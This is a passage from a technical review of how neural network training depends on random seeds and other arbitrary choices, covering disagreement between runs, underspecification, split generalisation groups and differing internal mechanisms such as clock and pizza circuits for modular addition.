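Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of the upper limit and give an example that reaches it. In the example, four simple classifiers are each right on 75 of 100 points, the best any classifier of that type can do, and any two of them disagree on 50 points. The paper also reports a search for the greatest possible disagreement on real records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of the people. Ordinary training with different seeds need not produce models that disagree this much.

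Networks trained with different seeds tend to have disagreement rates near the middle of the range. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) finds that two networks' disagreement rate nearly equals their error rate. Jordan's networks fit this pattern, with 5.19% disagreement after 128 epochs and an average error of 5.58% after 64 epochs.

The two rates are equal if the networks, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose the task has two classes, cat and dog, and consider all the pictures that a share $q$ of trained networks call a cat. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these pictures really are cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong on a cat with probability $1-q$ and on a dog with probability $q$, so its error rate on these pictures is

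$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which also has probability $2q(1-q)$. With two classes and a 5% error rate, the networks would disagree on 5% of pictures and both be wrong on another 2.5%, so each would share half its errors with the other.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show the limits of estimating a model's error from disagreement between training runs. Calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and checking calibration on a new dataset requires the correct labels, which a developer could use to measure the error directly.

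For models that predict a number, the score of an average of two models reveals how much they differ. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\big] = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\bar f$ is the average of the two models' outputs. If both models have an error of 0.10 and their average has an error of 0.08, their mean squared difference is 0.08. If averaging brings no improvement, the models make the same predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that combining language models trained with different seeds lowers the loss, which would be impossible if the seeds had all produced the same function.

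The identity also shows when a low loss forces models to agree. Averaging the outputs of two networks of size $n$ gives a network of size $2n$. Let $R_n$ be the lowest error that any network of size $n$ can reach. Two networks that reach it have a mean squared difference of at most $4(R_n - R_{2n})$, so they must nearly agree if doubling the size would barely reduce the lowest possible error. However, ordinary training may end with an error well above $R_n$. If each network's error is 0.01 above $R_n$, the limit on their mean squared difference rises by 0.04.

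### Fifty pretraining runs

The PolyPythia models allow the same comparison for language-model pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 runs of 143,000 steps each, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

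They conclude that pretraining is largely stable. Except in two runs, models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and they improved at about the same points in training. But their individual answers were much less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa between seeds was about 0.5. If four answers were equally popular, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models chose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

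The agreement was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, perhaps because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers. It fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there. Over the rest of training, each run's answers moved closer to its own final answers but not to those of other runs. A late checkpoint therefore contains information about its own run that other finished models don't provide.

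Both exceptions were runs of the largest model in which the loss jumped suddenly, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, began to deviate long before the test scores dropped, but this was clear only in hindsight. When van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final performance from an incomplete run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and nobody could predict them from the average result of the other eight.

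### Differences in probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a disagreement rate ignores most of this information. Suppose one model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both prefer the same word, so they agree, although the second model is much more confident. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence captures the difference:

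$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example it is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, averaged this divergence over pairs of PolyPythia models with different seeds and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and followed the models from the first step to step 128,000. The divergence between seeds went through four phases.

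| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Give all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Get better at using long contexts |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, every model's loss kept falling while the models became less like one another. A falling loss therefore does not indicate that runs are converging on the same predictions.

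In the last phase, larger models became more alike again, and faster, while the smallest ended with about the same divergence as before training. They were alike at the start because none of them had learned anything, but by the end their predictions differed even though they had all learned a great deal.

The averages also hide differences between kinds of words. By the end of training, models with different seeds agreed closely on common tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but their predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had before training.

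Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds include seed 3, one of van der Wal and colleagues' two outliers at 410 million weights. Seed 3 is in four of the ten pairs at that size and probably raises the average divergence. The largest models may therefore agree more closely than the published average implies, which would strengthen the trend with size. It is unknown whether that trend continues in models thousands of times larger.

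In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) excluded both outliers and compared the divergence between the remaining seeds with the effects of model size and fine-tuning. Finished models with 410 million weights trained from different seeds diverged by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Models of different sizes diverged by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte, and fine-tuning changed a model by a median of 0.40 bits per byte, though this was measured in other model families. The effect of the seed is small by comparison, but it accumulates over a passage. The test passages averaged 972 bytes. If the same rate held for text that the models wrote themselves, a passage of that length would provide about 97 bits of evidence about which of two seeds had produced it.

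### Why distance between weights misleads

It may seem simpler to subtract one model's weights from another's and measure the distance. But many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the two standard reasons. In a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j x + b_j)$$

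the order of the hidden units doesn't affect the sum. And if $\sigma$ is the common ReLU function, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, multiplying $w_j$ and $b_j$ by 10 and dividing $a_j$ by 10 also leaves the output unchanged.

A network with two hidden units and no biases shows how misleading the distance can be. Let the incoming weights be 1 and −2 and the outgoing weights 5 and 1, so that

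$$f(x) = 5\,\sigma(x) + \sigma(-2x)$$

Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, −2, 5, 1) to (−2, 1, 1, 5). The distance between the lists is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, although both networks compute the same function. A network with all its weights at zero, which outputs zero for every input, is closer to the original, at a distance of about 5.6. Averaging the two lists gives (−0.5, −0.5, 3, 3), and a network with these weights outputs 0 for an input of 1, while both originals output 5.

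Real networks trained from different seeds have the same problem. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer often learns essentially the same features in every run, and that the runs differ mainly in which unit carries which feature. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one image classifier to match those of another trained separately. They could then average the two networks' weights with no rise in loss along the straight line between them, although they also found a case where reordering was not enough. Kwok and colleagues found that, even without reordering, weight distance correlated strongly with the rise in loss along that line in some experiments but not in general.

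Weights can also keep changing after predictions have nearly settled. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in pretraining, the squared distance of the weights from an earlier checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence in predictions grew much more slowly. With ten times as many steps, the squared distance would grow about tenfold and the divergence only about 1.4 to 2.1 times. The researchers suggest that this may be because hidden units are interchangeable. But a run would have to move a long way through weight space to swap two units, so gradual changes that hardly affect the output could also explain it.

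### From familiar inputs to rare ones

When runs have almost the same distribution accuracy, a developer can use one run to predict how well another will perform on average. Low disagreement or a low KL divergence supports a stronger claim, that the runs will mostly respond alike to everyday inputs. How much this reveals about a particular kind of input depends on how common that kind is. If two models disagree on a share $D$ of all familiar inputs, and a category $C$ makes up a share $P(C)$ of them, then their disagreement within the category is at most

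$$D_C \le \frac{D}{P(C)}$$

If two models disagree on 1% of test inputs, they can disagree on at most 5% of a category that makes up a fifth of those inputs. They could disagree on every input in a category that makes up 1% or less. Agreement on these familiar inputs places no limit on how differently the models respond to kinds of input that never occur in the test data.

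## Differences in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

To compare runs off-distribution, an experimenter needs a probe: a set of test inputs for which the training data left the model's response undetermined. Let $Q$ be the distribution of probe inputs, $f_s$ the model that seed $s$ produces, and $g$ a rule that fits the training data. The score of a run is the share of probe inputs on which the model gives the same answer as the rule:

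$$S_Q(s) = P_{x \sim Q}\big[f_s(x) = g(x)\big]$$

Studies should report the whole distribution of these scores across seeds, not only the mean. A mean of 70% could come from runs that each follow the rule on about 70% of inputs, or from 70% of runs always following the rule and the rest never following it.

A probe is informative only if the competing rules disagree on it. If a second rule gives a different answer from $g$ on a share $\delta$ of the probe, a model that follows the second rule perfectly scores $1-\delta$. For the pictures in Hubinger's talk, swapping the colours makes $\delta$ equal to 1, so a shape detector scores 100% and a colour detector scores 0%. Blurring the original pictures would also make them unfamiliar, but colour and shape would still give the same answer, so $\delta$ would be 0 and the scores couldn't show which cue a network uses.

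Off-distribution results depend on the probe used, so the same set of trained models can look consistent on one probe and very inconsistent on another.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

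On new MNLI sentence pairs, all 100 models had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This works often enough in ordinary text, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

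HANS contains 30 kinds of sentence pair. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 models on six of them.

| Kind of pair | Does the shortcut work? | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | No | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Noun taken from a phrase such as "behind the manager" | No | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Clause taken from after "unless" | No | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Passive sentence turned round | No | 0% | 4% | 1% |
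| One half of an "or" sentence | No | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Phrase such as "by the actor" left out | Yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the shortcut and correct grammar give the same answer, so a high score there is no evidence of grammatical knowledge. They give different answers on the passives, but nearly every model got nearly every passive wrong. A researcher would therefore find almost no path dependence by testing only passives, but a great deal by testing only swapped subjects and objects.

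### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The usual test doesn't favour any of these models, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

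The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

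Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, so retraining with another seed should produce the same flaw. Underspecification instead makes runs differ. The BERT models' shared failure on passives looks more like a structural failure, while their varied results on swapped subjects and objects look like underspecification.

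D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, each with a different random seed, and tested them on corrupted versions of the test photographs.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The correlations between scores on different kinds of damage were weak, and none was distinguishable from zero. A network that performed unusually well on pixelated images was not reliably better on images with altered contrast. A developer therefore can't identify a generally robust seed by testing on only one kind of damage.

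On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy varied by only 0.2 points between seeds. Yet two networks disagreed on 51% of those pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same classes.

### Runs that split into two groups

The BERT scores were spread out over a wide range. In other experiments, runs fall into separate groups, each following its own rule.

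Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For all the training questions, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). For example, both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The probe used sentences for which the rules give different results, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule turns this into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives correct English. Scores on the probe range from 0% for a model that always follows the linear rule to 100% for one that always follows the hierarchical rule.

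One study trained models with 50 random seeds on each of several data mixtures. Every model reached 100% on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, some runs settled at 100% and others at 0%, even with the same data. The scores of other runs kept swinging during training, so their final results depend on when training stops. The runs form two clear groups only when these unstable runs are excluded.

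Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the grammar task with 80 seeds per setting and varied the model size. The three-layer runs formed a single group scoring around 70%. Most six-layer runs scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs of the half-billion-weight model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because its models had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.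 This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the models had been trained on MMLU questions and randomizing whole layers changes a model more than an ordinary change of seed does.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss, which changes smoothly as a model improves, to check whether the split was an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The two groups remained, which the researchers confirmed with Hartigan's dip test, a measure of how far the observed distribution lies from the closest distribution with a single peak ($p < 0.001$ for the Qwen models). The loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds.

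There can also be more groups than the experimenter planned for. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, with 15 combinations of initialization and data-order seeds for each setting. The training data fitted two rules. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every probe string had equal numbers but faulty nesting, as in "())(".

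Most models fell into the two expected groups. A small third group accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. These models rejected ")(" but accepted "())(", which gave them an intermediate score that could be mistaken for partial learning of nesting. Only their answers to individual strings revealed the rule they were using. All of them had one layer and were trained without weight decay. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings that a model should reject.

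Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule a model learned, so the seed alone does not explain the groups among all 270 models. The seed also mattered in models with two or three layers. Weight decay shifted two-layer models toward nesting, and models with one or three layers toward counting.

### A split among five seeds

As few as five training runs can reveal differences in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) added a new output layer to networks pretrained on captioned images. They then fine-tuned the networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same or different, using five seeds per setting.

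The best setting was a vision transformer trained on pairs of black squiggles. Its median accuracy was 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects, none of which had appeared in fine-tuning. But one of the five seeds did substantially worse on unfamiliar objects, as did two of the five in the second-best setting, a ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters. The runs in each setting differed only in their random seed, so changing the seed was enough to change how well a network could judge sameness in new kinds of object.

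Those failures do not show up in the median over five seeds. Five runs are also too few to tell how common such failures are. With one failure in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. Tartaglini and colleagues saw no such split in their other settings, but if one run in five fails, a set of five runs will include no failures about a third of the time.

### Clusters, continua and rare outcomes

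Whether runs form clusters or a continuum affects what a small sample can show. If scores lie along a continuum with one peak, ten runs are enough to roughly estimate its centre and width. If 1% of runs belong to a separate cluster, ten runs will probably all come from the main one, and their narrow spread won't show that the other exists.

The same models can form clusters in their weights without a gap in their scores. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, re-examined the 100 BERT models by averaging the weights of pairs of them. Most models fell into one of two groups, and loss rose along the straight line between members of different groups. Models in one group relied more on word overlap, and models in the other did better on that part of HANS. But the link was gradual, as members of the better group near the boundary behaved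 a little more like the other group.

If a share $p$ of runs belongs to a cluster, the probability that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Share of runs in the cluster | 5 runs miss it | 50 runs miss it | 100 runs miss it | 300 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
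| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

A researcher needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member of a cluster that makes up 1% of runs. If $n$ runs all behave alike, the 95% upper limit on the share that would behave otherwise is roughly $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 runs. The approximation is poor for small samples. For five runs it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. These figures assume that the experimenter would recognize a member of the cluster, which requires a probe on which it behaves differently.

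Nobody can afford hundreds of pretraining runs of a large model, so researchers can only assume that rare clusters are absent or infer it from smaller models.

### Fine-tuning from a shared base

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model have most of their training in common. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their BERT models would have varied more if each had been pretrained separately. D'Amour and colleagues tested something close to this by pretraining BERT five times, fine-tuning each copy 20 times, and measuring how much the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

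On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between a model's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same pretraining run resembled one another more than expected by chance. The published F statistic of 9.66 implies that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance and fine-tuning for the rest. On a pronoun-resolution task, the pretraining seed accounted for about 26%. Both percentages are rough estimates because there were only five pretraining runs, but repeatedly fine-tuning a single pretrained model would not have revealed the variation due to the pretraining seed.

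An Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, proposes that how much fine-tuned models differ on unfamiliar inputs depends on how thoroughly their base model was pretrained. Loss often rises between the weights of fine-tuned copies of BERT, but not between those of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining. The post suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run picks it up. It predicts that the largest language models of its time, which had trained on their data only once, would behave more like BERT. It offers no direct test, and some of its evidence comes from experiments with a single pair of models.

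Results on image classifiers are mixed. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from one base pretrained on 300 million images. On pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the smaller networks trained from scratch. On pictures with altered contrast, it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller networks. However, the smaller networks were right on only 9% of the altered-contrast pictures, which left little room for their accuracy to vary.

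Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a two-billion-weight speech recognition model to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks with six different seeds. Every run started from identical weights, including those in the parts being trained. On new audiobook recordings, the resulting models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

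Given Jordan's result on lucky seeds, such a spread might be only noise from a finite test set. Ginjala and colleagues checked this for the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups. They used nearly four times as many test recordings, which made each run's ratio about nine times more precise. The standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22, so the models really did differ. Data order was probably the main cause, because switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left most of the variation in place. Rounding differences in the hardware may also have contributed.

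### Small data and weak pressure

One objection is that the training data in these experiments barely constrain which rule a model learns, because the datasets are small or deliberately ambiguous. Runs might agree if the data favoured one rule more strongly.

How consistently seeds generalise can depend on the training data. The grammar models of Qin and colleagues were also trained to copy statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle of another, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, and they covered at least 50 sentence structures, training reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. With 5 to 20 structures, runs were unstable and inconsistent. In the Qwen experiment, most of the smaller models failed when MMLU was 5% of the data, and at 10% some failed and others succeeded. Above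 20%, all 80 seeds scored at about chance or higher. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10%.

More data doesn't always reduce the variation between runs, however. In the 80-seed grammar experiment, some runs still learned the linear rule when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical one. Zhao and colleagues think this may reflect a lack of variety. For the speech model, going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes instead of one also increased it. The variation shrank on most measures only when Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours that included more difficult recordings, and it did not disappear.

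A simple model shows why agreement among seeds can be hard to interpret. Suppose the data give rule A an average advantage $m$ over rule B, and the seed adds a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A run follows B if the sum is below zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With no advantage, half the runs follow B. With an advantage of $2\sigma$ the share is 2.3%, and with $3\sigma$ it is 0.13%. In this model, a larger advantage makes B runs rarer but never eliminates them. An experiment with 80 seeds would contain no B runs 16% of the time at $2\sigma$ and 90% of the time at $3\sigma$.

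Even if weak pressure causes a split, training is still path dependent for that probe. The objection concerns whether the result would hold for another training set. The size of that set alone can't answer this, because even a large dataset can contain few examples that distinguish two particular rules. Nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous about subjects and objects, yet 100 models trained on it ranged from 0% to about 67% accuracy on that distinction.

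## Differences in internal mechanism

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still compute it differently. For example, exclusive-or returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A". They agree on all four input combinations, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. To find out whether training is path dependent in the mechanism it produces, an experimenter has to look inside the networks and decide how much detail counts. There are four main levels of description.

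- Weights: the full list of numbers, which practically never matches between runs with different seeds.
- Features: the quantities that a network's internal activity represents, such as whether a picture contains an edge.
- Circuits: the components that take part in a computation, and what each passes on to the next.
- Algorithm: the procedure that those steps carry out, whatever components implement it.

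Networks with identical weights match at every level, but networks with the same algorithm may have little else in common.

### The clock and the pizza

The standard test case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59 and found two different procedures among them. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one of these, the clock.

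Both procedures start by placing the numbers on a circle. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network computes with the coordinates of these points, (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

A clock network adds the two angles, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

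Here the result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, which is the number 1.

A pizza network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), well inside the circle, at an angle of 15°. In general, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

so it lies in the direction of half the sum, or exactly opposite if the first cosine is negative. Doubling the angle gives the answer either way, since 15° doubles to 30° and 195° doubles to 390°, which is 30° again. The doubling needs no multiplication, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. In the example, this approximation gives 27°, and the nearest number on the circle is still 1.

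The pizza procedure fails when two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The sums 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10 have the same midpoint, so a pizza can't separate them, while a clock can. The weakness is visible in the scores that the two procedures give to a candidate answer $c$, where $\omega$ is the angle of one step:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

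Real pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at certain differences between $a$ and $b$. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With all their circles, both networks are correct on all 3,481 pairs of numbers that a modulus of 59 allows, so there is no other input on which they could disagree. The difference in mechanism still matters for predicting what happens if someone damages or edits the network.

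Whether a network became a clock or a pizza depended mainly on a setting, the proportion in which Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a fixed, uniform version. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can provide the multiplication a clock needs. Networks with more normal attention became clocks and those with less became pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Each network kept its proportion for the whole run, so this is not evidence that a run's history matters. The comparison also leaves out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. The researchers left the others for later study.

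### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas implement the same algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which is the same algorithm whether it uses a queue or a linked list.

The proposed algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks one modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, to find 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12, the theorem uses the remainders of 13 after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that do so after division by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so it is the answer.

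59 is prime, so it has no factors to use this way, but a network can do something similar with waves. On one circle of 59 places in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, consecutive numbers were 17 places apart. Seven steps of 17 make 119 places, or two full turns plus one place, so numbers that differ by 7 were neighbours. A unit tuned to this circle responds most strongly to one number, slightly less to the numbers 7 away on either side, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset.

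One wave barely singles out the right answer. If the right answer scores 1, the number 7 away scores 0.994. The network therefore adds several waves with different frequencies $f_\ell$:

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(c-a-b)}{n}\right)$$

With that network's three main frequencies (17, 3 and 44), and ignoring the pizza's extra factor, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

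$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a modulus of 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead above 0.5. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

To test whether trained networks work like this, the researchers replaced the networks' units with fitted waves. In networks without attention, they could do this in every layer and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, the layers after the first needed extra terms that depend on $a+b$. The number of frequencies also varied with the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (a learned position for each number) used every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding an embedding or more layers reduced this to a handful, for unknown reasons.

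A description can also be so abstract that every correct network fits it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that all these networks approximate the same map, from pairs of points on a circle to a single point, through different intermediate representations. But that map is modular addition in geometric form. The wave algorithm is a more informative description, because a network that had memorized all 3,481 answers would not fit it.

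| What one compares | Two clocks with different frequencies | A clock and a pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different | Different |
| Steps from circle to answer | Same | Different |
| Use of several waves to select the answer | Same | Same |
| Answers | Same | Same |

If changing the seed changes the frequencies in a network's clock circuit, training is path dependent in the network's weights and features but not in its circuit or algorithm. If changing some input to training produces a pizza circuit instead of a clock, the circuit changes too, but the algorithm does not, according to McCracken and colleagues.

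### Shared features with different weights

Networks can also compute the same features and still behave differently. The Ising model from physics is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up ($\sigma = 1$) or down ($\sigma = -1$). At low temperatures the magnets mostly line up, and at high temperatures they point at random. Two quantities help tell these phases apart, the energy $E$ and the magnetization $M$:

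$$E = -\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \sigma_i\sigma_j, \qquad M = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

A 16 × 16 grid that wraps round at the edges has 256 magnets and 512 neighbouring pairs. Suppose two networks compute both quantities and call a grid ordered if

$$-u\,\frac{E}{512} + v\,\frac{|M|}{256} > 0.5$$

with $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.1$ in one network, and the reverse in the other.

| Grid | Score with most weight on energy | Score with most weight on magnetization |
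|---|---|---|
| All magnets aligned | 1 (ordered) | 1 (ordered) |
| Random | about 0 (disordered) | about 0 (disordered) |
| Left half up, right half down | 0.79 (ordered) | 0.09 (disordered) |

If the training data contained only grids like the first two, it would not determine the weights $u$ and $v$, so runs could differ on the third grid even if they had the same features.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi et al., 2025), a fuller account of the work behind the talk *Same features, different encodings*, compares two styles of training on this task and on modular addition. Scaling up the initial weights made networks grok, whereas networks with smaller initial weights learned steadily. The data, architecture and regularization stayed the same.

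On the Ising task, the final-layer units tracked the energy in both styles of training. However, the researchers had included ordered grids with unusually low magnetization so that networks would rely on energy. The result shows that runs agree when the data favour one feature, but it does not test how they behave when the data favour neither.

On modular addition, with a modulus of 113, both styles produced units that each specialized in one frequency. To measure this, the researchers broke down each unit's weights into waves with strengths $\tilde w_\nu$ and calculated

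$$\frac{\sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^2\right)^2}$$

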